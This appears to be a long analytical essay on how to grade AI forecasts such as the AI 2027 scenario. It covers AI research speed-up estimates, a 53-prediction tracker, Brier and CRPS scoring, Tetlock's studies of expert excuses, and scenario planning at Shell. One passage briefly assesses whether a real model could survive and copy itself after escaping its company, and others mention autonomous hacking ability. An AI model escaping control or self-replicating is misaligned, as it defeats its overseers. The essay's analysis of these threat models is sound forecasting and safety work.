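| What speeds up | If labour is 1.7 times as fast | If overall progress is 1.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' labour | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Software research | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Overall progress | 1.15 | 1.7 |

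The scenario's figure of 1.9 belongs in the middle row. An overall pace of 1.7 requires software research to be about 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the scenario has even at the end of the year. The speed-up therefore appears to be ahead of *AI 2027*. The August estimate for labour implies 1.3, which is well behind the scenario. Comparing the two figures of 1.7 directly would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

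Cotra thinks the true speed-up of labour may be closer to 10x, because each discovery makes the next one harder and researchers have to keep getting faster to hold the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. That agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, AI made experienced programmers slower.

The five-month lead over the scenario is uncertain. If the pace for all developers, 1.4, is more accurate and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast and software research about 1.6 times as fast. The software figure is below the scenario's for the end of 2026, and METR's low value of 1.3 for the pace reduces it to about 1.5. So whether the world is ahead of the scenario or behind it, and by how much, depends on which models go into the index. Anthropic's figures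 alone are arguably the right comparison, since the scenario describes the leading company, but they may exaggerate the change.

It is also unclear how much of the reversal came from a real change in AI's effect on progress and how much from a change in the evidence. The February grading estimated the speed-up at the end of 2025, when METR thinks other factors were still important. Both assessments would be correct if the speed-up rose rapidly during 2026. The November update includes such a path, in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 by November. But less than three months before that update, the most aggressive of the team's models had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. Either something very unlikely happened, or the models were wrong and AI had been helping more than outsiders could see.

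Later graders may find this no easier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR report published on 20 November that models are quickly gaining the skills AI research requires, and that those skills are becoming more difficult to measure.

### Fifty-three predictions

An independent tracker takes a different approach and assigns each of 53 predictions a status. It belongs to someone in Hamburg who helps organisations adopt AI and has no connection with the scenario's authors. AI agents collect the evidence, and the owner approves every change of status. After about a year, the results were:

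| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The owner's summary is that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. Another 22 are emerging or not yet testable, so the 51% doesn't mean that the scenario is only half right. Of the 31 predictions with a clear verdict, 27, or 87%, have a favourable one. Both percentages are compatible with a world moving at 65% of the forecast pace, because every prediction could still come true, but later, and "confirmed" doesn't show how late a prediction was.

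The owner reads the results as showing that the scenario's risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. In this reading, most capability predictions are running behind, while those about safety, security and government are on time or early. The tally doesn't clearly support the claim about capabilities, since only four predictions are marked as behind. Four would be a majority only if the list had at most seven capability predictions. Otherwise, the owner must be counting some of the "emerging" predictions as late.

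The main example of a risk that arrived early is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws in widely used software without human help. The tracker matches this to Agent-2, the AI that the story's leading company has in early 2027, and so counts it as about a year early.

### Did risks come before capabilities?

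Finding security flaws is a capability, and it becomes a risk when someone could use it to do harm. A grader who counts it only as a risk will make progress in capabilities look slow. The scenario treats hacking as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic's security team similarly described the model's abilities as a consequence of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This supports the scenario's claim about where hacking ability comes from, but not the idea that a danger arrived without the skill that causes it.

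Whether hacking ability arrived out of order depends on which passage of AI 2027 the grader compares it with. In the scenario's section on late 2025, the training that teaches Agent-1 to code also makes it "a good hacker". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by a forecasting company, compares the real model's hacking ability with that passage. It also compares the model with Agent-2 on whether an AI that escaped from its company could survive and copy itself, and says the real model "hasn't reached that level".

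The choice of passage determines whether the world looks behind the scenario or ahead of it. The announcement came 12 months after the scenario was published. If it matches Agent-1 in early December 2025, eight months after publication, the pace is 8/12, or 0.67, almost exactly the average that Lifland and Kokotajlo found. If it matches Agent-2 in January 2027, 21 months after publication, the pace is 21/12, or 1.75. Agent-1 is the better match for hacking in general, because the scenario mentions hacking there. Agent-2 may better match the scale of what the model did, since an AI can be good at hacking without being able to find thousands of flaws on its own. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought AI was very strong at helping human hackers but were unsure how much it could do without them.

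Government events, by contrast, don't have to wait for any particular capability. In the story, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, about half a year earlier. This is a real case in the tracker of something outside the technology moving faster than the story.

Other political matches are looser. In February 2026 the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to cross certain lines, and a federal judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch compares this with a passage set in May 2027, in which people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired. The passage concerns individuals, whereas the government acted against a whole company. FutureSearch also observes that OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, behaved more like the company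 in the story. Because the two events share only a theme, the gap of more than a year between them can't be used to calculate how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario.

FutureSearch's reviewer acknowledges that "it's hard to evaluate a story for accuracy", because there is no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came, and invites readers to compare the text with events. This method picks out resemblances. The reviewer notes one missing parallel, China, but gives no list of predictions that would let a reader count the failures. FutureSearch is also not a complete outsider, since its forecasters contributed to the timeline forecast published with *AI 2027*, where they gave the latest dates. After listing the parallels, the reviewer moved the company's forecast for a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

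To show that risks came first, the tracker would have to compare predictions that fell due at about the same time. Its clearest example of the world being behind AI 2027 is a benchmark score from mid-2025, while the clearest example of it being ahead is a model from April 2026. Between those dates, estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from 5.5 months to four. If AI progress in general was speeding up, a prediction checked in April would look better than one checked the previous summer, whether or not it concerned risk.

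## What can forecasting tournaments contribute?

The people who graded *AI 2027* had to decide afterwards which passage to compare with which event, and whether a capability that arrived late still counted. Organisers of forecasting tournaments settle both matters in advance by writing precise questions with deadlines. They then collect probabilities from many people and score everyone by the same rule.

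The best-known tournaments began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded five university teams to find better ways of collecting and combining forecasts. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, a chapter by members of one team, the Good Judgment Project, describes over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, such as the 2012 Russian presidential election. IARPA used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this score is twice the one used so far, so someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25.

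The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead that team. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) explain that a tournament question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. The question "Will anyone publish a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027?" passes this test, but "Will AI transform mathematics?" does not.

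Because everyone answers the same questions, a tournament also supplies a baseline. Kokotajlo wanted his critics to write a rival story before they judged his, but a rival set of probabilities is much easier to produce. Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. But Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters' results become hard to distinguish from random guessing when they predict events three to five years away, and *What 2026 looks like* covered five years.

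### A month late or never

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will automate coding by the end of 2026. If it happens in January 2027, their Brier score is 0.64, the same as if it never happened. Someone who gave it 10%, because they expected it in the 2040s, gets 0.01.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later it grades its own predictions without changing their wording. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

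The authors say that most of the misses were wrong about timing more than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They also marked as a miss their 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which later came true as well. They still count both as misses because they think a forecast must be specific enough to be wrong about timing.

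A prediction needs a date by which it can fail, but that doesn't mean every failure should receive the same penalty. The chip prediction may have taken four years to come true instead of one, which is a serious error of pace, yet a prediction that came true in the thirteenth month would have received the same mark. Timing also explains less of the record than the two examples suggest, since counting both as hits would raise the hit rate only to 51%.

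Without probabilities, we can't tell whether 48% is good. The forecasters point out that they mostly predict unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and that someone who always predicted nothing unusual would score well. They judged the odds well if they privately gave each prediction about a 50% chance, but they were badly overconfident if they gave each one 80%, and far too cautious if they gave each one 25%.

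### Scoring every deadline at once

A better method is to ask forecasters how likely the milestone is to have arrived by each possible date, and to grade the answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible deadline, the grader squares the gap between the forecast probability of arrival by then and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone had arrived and 0 if it hadn't. The score is the total over all deadlines:

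CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by time t, and H(t) is 0 before it arrives and 1 afterwards. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier score over every deadline. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. If time is measured in months, so is the score, and a forecaster who was certain of one date scores the number of months by which they were wrong.

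Three hypothetical forecasters predict when a milestone will arrive. The storyteller is certain that it will arrive at the end of December 2026. The cautious forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 2026 and 2027, and the sceptic spreads it evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The table compares their Brier scores on the question "Will it arrive by the end of 2026?" with their CRPS in months.

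| Arrival | Brier: storyteller | Brier: cautious | Brier: sceptic | CRPS: storyteller | CRPS: cautious | CRPS: sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month early | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 41 |
| One month late | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Five years late | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 60 | 56 | 10 |

If the milestone arrives one month after the deadline instead of one month before it, the storyteller's Brier score goes from perfect to the worst possible and the sceptic's does the opposite, but the CRPS hardly changes. The sceptic has the best CRPS only when the milestone is years away.

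Stating one date with certainty is still risky, because the storyteller beats the cautious forecaster only if that date is wrong by less than about 2.2 months. A scenario writer who thinks a wide range of dates is plausible would therefore score better, on average, by publishing that range alongside the story.

If the milestone hasn't arrived when the grader wants to stop, the total up to that day is still a fair score, as long as the grader chose the day in advance. One distant milestone can dominate the score for a whole list, because a ten-year error counts as much as 120 one-month errors. Using the logarithm of the waiting time fixes this. For a forecast of a single date, the CRPS is then the absolute value of the log ratio that measures the error in pace.

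But the CRPS doesn't detect errors of order. The invented forecaster whose two milestones arrived on each other's dates was a year late on coding and a year early on the conjecture, which gives a CRPS of 12 months for each. The scores would have been the same if both milestones had arrived a year late, in the forecast order. To score order, a tournament has to include questions about it.

### When is "off on timing" an excuse?

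When a predicted event doesn't happen on time, forecasters often say they were right about everything except the date. Tetlock studied this defence, among others, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's chapter on the book, each participant divided ten points among three possible outcomes of an event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

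According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, the average expert was barely more accurate than random guessing, about as accurate as well-informed outsiders, and much less accurate than good statistical models. Scoblic and Tetlock recall that events experts had called certain happened only 80% of the time. The worst forecasters were "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big idea, while "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own, did better.

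Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their minds with how much Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, required. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs made only 19% of the required change and foxes 59%. After a successful one, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes 60%. Foxes therefore learned about equally from success and failure, while hedgehogs learned mostly from success.

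The experts used seven defences for forecasts that had failed. The examples and checks in this table apply them to AI.

| Defence | How an AI forecaster might use it | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "I assumed that companies would keep building bigger models" | Did the forecast state that condition? |
| An outside shock intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | Did the shock actually delay this milestone? |
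| Almost right | "It scored 84%, and I said 85%" | Would the forecaster give a rival the same credit? |
| Just off on timing | "It will happen next year" | Is there a new date, and does the same delay fit other milestones? |
| Nobody could have known | "AI is unpredictable" | Did the forecaster give a wide range beforehand? |
| The right mistake | "It was better to warn people too early" | Was it presented as a warning or as a forecast? |
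| Bad luck | "I said 80%, so I expected to be wrong sometimes" | Do events given 80% happen about 80% of the time? |

A forecaster's claim to have been "almost right" can be true. Tetlock tested this defence by giving partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with the foxes only when the credit was implausibly large. LeCompte adds that hedgehogs did not allow their rivals the same defence. A grader who gives *AI 2027* credit for milestones that are merely late should do the same for a sceptic whose predicted slowdown may also be late.

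A forecaster who says a scenario was only "off on timing" makes a testable claim by giving a new date, and the test is better if the same correction has to fit several milestones. Without a new date, the defence is an excuse that would fit any outcome. *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder 23 months after its publication. If the scenario's only error was that events move at a steady 0.65 times the forecast pace, the coder should arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. At 0.75 times the forecast pace, it should arrive in October 2027. If there is still no superhuman coder at the end of 2028, the defence will have failed, because the pace for this milestone will have been at most about half the forecast, well below the averages that the scenario's own team has measured.

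A reversal is harder to excuse as an error of timing, because a single delay would make every milestone late and none early. In the invented forecast, one milestone was a year late and the other a year early. A forecaster who blames timing for both errors needs a separate correction for each milestone, and anyone could defend any forecast that way.

### Imagining a story makes it seem likelier

Tetlock also asked experts to work through scenarios, partly hoping to make them more open-minded. Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially when it involved change. More detail strengthened the effect, much as Tversky and Kahneman had found with shorter descriptions. The probabilities experts gave to a set of alternatives could add up to well over 100%.

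Surprisingly, foxes were more susceptible than hedgehogs. They could see how each of many stories might come true, and gave too much credit to all of them. LeCompte reports limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, again especially for foxes.

Scenario writers who form their probabilities while writing would do better to record them first, along with those of the main alternatives, and check that the total is 100%. Any later change then needs a reason other than the vividness of the story. A written record also protects against hindsight bias. Tetlock's experts tended to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

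### How tournament forecasters did on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and revising them in teams. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and good written reasons.

By the time the institute checked the forecasts, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI achieved:

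| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise here, as it later was for LEAP's panellists. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

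Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. An AI scenario will probably be less accurate than the same algorithms on most questions of this kind. It can prove useful only on questions where it predicts a break from the trend, so a grader should report scores on those questions separately.

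The tournament also produced forecasts that a grader could score with the CRPS. Participants forecast the arrival date of an advanced AI system, defined by four tests that included a two-hour Turing test. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. An arrival in 2028 would fall outside both ranges.

Asking for a whole curve also keeps the probability of arrival from falling as the deadline moves later. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but 3% by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. The later deadline includes all the earlier years, so the two answers in each pair can't both be right.

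In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 forecasters made predictions over shorter periods and came closer. They were nearly exact on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, where they expected a score of 1.1 and AI reached 1.13. They expected 60% on a test of computer use, but AI scored 72.6%, and they expected 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, but AI scored 82%. Epoch AI found that many of them had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores, so part of the Cybench error may have come from misjudging what companies would report rather than what the models could do.

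The forecasters did worse at predicting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much. A fourth, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI stopped rating that risk, which shows that even a precise question can go unanswered if the measurement it relies on is no longer published.

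### Questions that separate one story from another

Accuracy on short-term questions didn't show whose view of the long term was right. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than other respondents, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

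One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They differ mainly over how strongly rising scores indicate progress towards human-level AI, and a forecast of next year's score can't settle that. More generally, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that tournaments are poorly suited to such subjects because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

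Scoblic and Tetlock propose starting with the scenarios and writing questions to fit them. They call the result a question cluster, a varied set of short-term questions whose answers would together show which of several futures is emerging. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, they suggest asking whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, whether it will take control of a disputed island, and when its state television will have more African viewers than Voice of America. No single answer would be conclusive, but several forecasts moving in the same direction would be an early warning, even before the answers are known.

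The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In the first, US-China tension rises while the AI industry booms. In the second, the industry booms and tension falls, helped by a shift to remote work. In the third, tension rises and the industry declines. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, forecast indicators such as trade, visas and job advertisements. The researchers then measured how far each forecast departed from the past trend, relative to the uncertainty of that trend.

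They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely, and the world followed the first. But a simple average of their indicators would have given a different answer. Advertisements for remote software jobs departed from the trend by 5.2, when the pandemic had sent people home, while the measure of tension departed by only 0.6. If movement away from a scenario counts as negative, the average is 0.86 for the second scenario, 0.33 for the first and −0.86 for the third. The researchers had wisely refused to combine the indicators this way so early. Somebody has to choose how to weight the questions in a cluster before the results are in.

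### How much would the answer change your mind?

Conditional trees are a way to choose better forecasting questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which earlier events would most change each person's answer, then turned the replies into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how their view of the extinction question would change if it did or didn't happen.

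From these numbers the researchers calculated the value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn from an answer. The Brier score gives a simple way to see how this works. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI will double the pace of AI research by 2028 at 50%, and so expects a Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster also gives a 40% chance that AI will have automated coding by the end of 2027. If it has, the chance of the doubling rises to 80%, and if it hasn't, it falls to 30%. The expected score once the answer about coding is known is:

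0.4 × (0.8 × 0.2) + 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.19

The answer therefore removes 24% of the forecaster's uncertainty. A more dramatic event would make the doubling 99% likely, but it has only a 2% chance of happening, so learning whether it happens would remove only 2% of the uncertainty. An ordinary event that could easily go either way is often a better test than the dramatic incidents scenario writers naturally pick.

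Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites. But the most informative question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths, removed only about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction. The evidence for the method is also thin. It comes from only eight raters, who made some judgements in under a minute. They were estimating how much they would learn, which nobody can check until the answers arrive. McCaslin and colleagues add that the process takes a lot of work.

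Conditional questions are particularly useful for testing structural claims. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the chance of extinction twice for each of four events, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much a person thinks the event matters, but not that the event causes the outcome. For example, a boom in computing power could produce both automated coding and faster research, so a forecaster could link the two without believing that one leads to the other.

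### One story in five questions

Suppose that the invented forecaster of early 2025 had a fuller story in mind, in which AI automates coding, automated coding speeds up AI research, and the resulting models prove the Riemann hypothesis. A tournament could have tested it with these questions:

| | Question | Answer in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In which month will a panel of outside experts, named now, agree that a leading company has an automated coder? | December 2026 |
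| 2 | In which month will someone publish a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis in which AI did much of the mathematics? | December 2027 |
| 3 | By the end of 2028, will an outside assessment imply that AI makes AI progress at least 1.5 times as fast, if there is an automated coder by the end of 2027, and if there isn't? | Much likelier if there is |
| 4 | Which will come first, the automated coder or the proof? | The automated coder |
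| 5 | Which will come first, the assessment in question 3 or the proof? | The assessment |

The first two questions are about dates, so a grader can score them with the CRPS. The third tests a structural claim, and the last two test the order. Question 1 also needs a panel, because the answer depends on whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. A clairvoyant might know this, but an ordinary grader can't observe a choice that the company never has to make.

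An order question has an answer as soon as the first of its two events happens. Question 4 was settled on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released the proof, although nobody yet knows when an automated coder will arrive. A forecaster who had been 85% sure that the coder would come first would get a Brier score of 0.72, and one who had put the chance at 50% would get 0.25.

Question 5 narrowly came out the other way. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, appeared 15 days before the proof. The story was therefore right that AI would speed up research before proving the Riemann hypothesis, but wrong that it would also automate coding first. A single question about the order would have missed one of these results. If the organisers had set the speed-up threshold at 2 instead of 1.5, the story would have been wrong on question 5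 too.

The five results are also less independent than they look, because the early proof affects three of them. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend varied questions so that one unusual event can't decide the whole cluster. A real tournament would add questions about parts of the story unrelated to mathematics, such as how many engineers AI companies employ.

Probabilities for the same deadline can imply an order even when nobody asks about one. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do the child's birthday party by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance for the mathematics paper. However she thought the two were connected, these forecasts imply at least a 60% chance that AI would end the year able to do the party but not the paper, and at most a 20% chance of the reverse.

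## What can scenario planning contribute?

Scenario planners write several contrasting stories about the same future period for companies and governments, then ask whether a plan would work in all of them. They usually do not assign probabilities, which tournament organisers want for every question, and many say a scenario should not be judged by whether it came true. Their work may still help a grader. The planners behind the field's most famous scenarios, at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, got a date badly wrong and then found ways to prepare separately for errors of pace and errors of order.

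### How Shell's planners built their stories

Pierre Wack, an economist, ran the part of Shell's planning department that wrote the scenarios. In *Scenarios* (1985), he argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. They are based on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when big shifts happen, which is when a company most needs them.

Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The four combinations gave four scenarios, but managers could not use them because they led only to obvious, conflicting strategies. It was more useful to separate the real uncertainties from what Wack calls predetermined elements, the future consequences of events that have already happened or almost certainly will. For example, if heavy monsoon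 rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the foothills within two days and Benares several days later.

The team looked for the predetermined elements in the oil market by asking what each producing country would want. Oil companies assumed that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but that much oil would earn its government more than it could usefully spend. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon shrink relative to its production. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so none had a good reason to meet the demand everyone was forecasting. By 1973 the team regarded a sharp rise in prices as predetermined, and only its date, its size and people's reactions as uncertain.

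Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, describe the version of the method that later planners use:

1. List the predetermined elements and the uncertainties, from technology to politics.
2. Draw arrows from causes to effects, and group the linked items into clusters.
3. Pick the two clusters that matter most to the organisation and have the least certain outcomes.
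4. Take two outcomes for each cluster and combine them into four stories, each running from the present to the same future year.
5. Test the organisation's plans against all four.

Each story must also be internally consistent, which includes having people act in their own interests. Wack's team used this check to challenge the many managers who expected oil to stay plentiful. The team wrote a "three-miracles" scenario in which it did, and showed what that required. Explorers had to find huge reserves in every oil province at once, although Shell's own staff gave each province only a 30% chance. (With just three independent provinces, the chance of finding them in all three would be under 3%.) Producers had to drain their only valuable resource to suit their customers. And no war or accident could ever interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to make up the loss.

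### A shock that came early

In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three of them included a disruption of oil supply in 1975, when an agreement on oil taxes was due for renegotiation. The disruption came in October 1973, with the Arab oil embargo. If the forecast date was the end of 1975, the disruption came after 13 months instead of 39, a pace multiplier of 3.

By the time of the embargo, Shell's team had already stopped relying on a date for the disruption. Its 1973 scenarios included two "phantoms", in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. The team thought both were illusions, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that failed to arrive. It chose those delays because a new oil facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay off.

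To deal with order, the planners simulated the shock coming before, during and after the next economic downturn, because they didn't know which would happen. This led Shell to prepare for a much deeper slump than it otherwise would have. Shell thus tested its plan against errors of pace with the phantoms and errors of order with the simulations, without anyone having to predict either. But the phantoms covered only delays, and in 1972 the team had expected the shock to come later than it did.

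It is less clear how much good this did. Shell (2013) states in an anniversary book that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". But Wack himself says that in the months after the 1972 presentations, at most a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them, and that the embargo convinced the managers who still had doubts. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, go further and say that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group in London had written them without involving enough senior leaders. Wack had good reason to exaggerate his team's influence, so his admission is more credible than the anniversary book.

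### What planners judge instead of accuracy

Wack recalls that his team first tried to write scenarios that wouldn't embarrass it when later compared with reality. After the disappointing response in 1972, it tried instead to change how managers saw the world, reasoning that a correct scenario is worthless if nobody acts on it. Paul Schoemaker, who did much to spread the method outside Shell, made a similar case in 1995 in MIT Sloan Management Review. His *Scenario Planning* presents the method as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision, and a way for managers to imagine a wider range of futures.

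Planners ask whether a set of scenarios is plausible and consistent, and whether it changed any decisions. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) add transparency, creativity and relevance to the list, but concede that the field has no standard objective criteria for quality. One result can be seen in Australia, where researchers found that the climate scenarios of 24 large companies used such different temperatures and assumptions that investors could hardly compare them, and a company could choose the scenario that made it look best.

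Plausibility is a particularly awkward criterion because it depends on what the audience already believes. Chermack and colleagues describe a set of scenarios from NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. In one scenario, the center became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006, the center's leaders rejected the set, partly because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote more familiar scenarios of their own. The center eventually adopted the integrator idea and formed partnerships with industry, and SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020. A grader who had asked the leaders about plausibility in 2006 would have marked down the most useful scenario in the set.

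### Do scenarios improve judgement?

The third criterion, changed decisions, is easier to test. The outcomes of those decisions are a poor measure because so much else affects them, so Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues examined experts' judgements instead in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies. The agencies invited company executives, government planners and other experts to assess real proposals for highways, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon.

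In the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after spending the morning on one, and a third time after hearing about all of them. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random but made sure each group had a similar mix of employers.

The workshops did not cure overconfidence, although scenario planners often promise this. In the second workshop, 69.5% of the judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, but average confidence only went from 81.1% to 81.4%. In earlier experiments reviewed by Phadnis and colleagues, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, but psychology students became more confident.

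The single scenario had a clearer effect. When experts changed their view of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, the new view was more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the group had found the investment wasteful, the new view was less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53%. The experts themselves had voted on which investments were useful, so part of this effect only shows that people agreed with what they had said an hour earlier.

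A more serious problem for the planners' criterion is that each expert read a randomly assigned scenario. The scenarios described different futures, so the workshop must have moved at least some experts towards a future that will not happen. A changed decision is evidence that a scenario was persuasive, but a false scenario can also be persuasive.

In the third workshop, 65% of the experts' recommendations were initially for the least flexible strategy, which committed the agency to specific projects. After the experts had worked with several scenarios, that figure fell to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. A flexible plan is sensible when nobody knows the pace or order of events. However, none of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only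 27 people, and the significance test treated every answer as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, report more favourable results from an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. None of these experiments tested anyone's judgement against what later happened.

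### Fifty years of *The Limits to Growth*

Researchers have made that check for another famous set of scenarios. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. Each run started from different assumptions. In the "standard run", growth continued until resources became scarce, and then food production, industrial output and finally population fell during the 21st century.

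In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner compared three of the runs with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best. The run in which technology solved most problems and the run in which societies chose to stop growing both fitted poorly. Many readers took this as a sign that the world was heading for collapse.

Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with newer data, a fourth run and ten variables, including birth and death rates, food and industrial output per person, pollution and human welfare. She measured how closely each run matched the data in two ways. One compared the latest values and how fast they were changing. The other measured the typical gap between the run and the data over the whole period, as a share of the size of the data so that she could compare variables in different units. This time the two closest runs were the technology run and a version of the standard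 run with twice the natural resources, not the standard run itself. Growth stops in both, but only the second ends in collapse, caused by pollution rather than scarcity. The run in which societies chose stability fitted worst, though often not by much.

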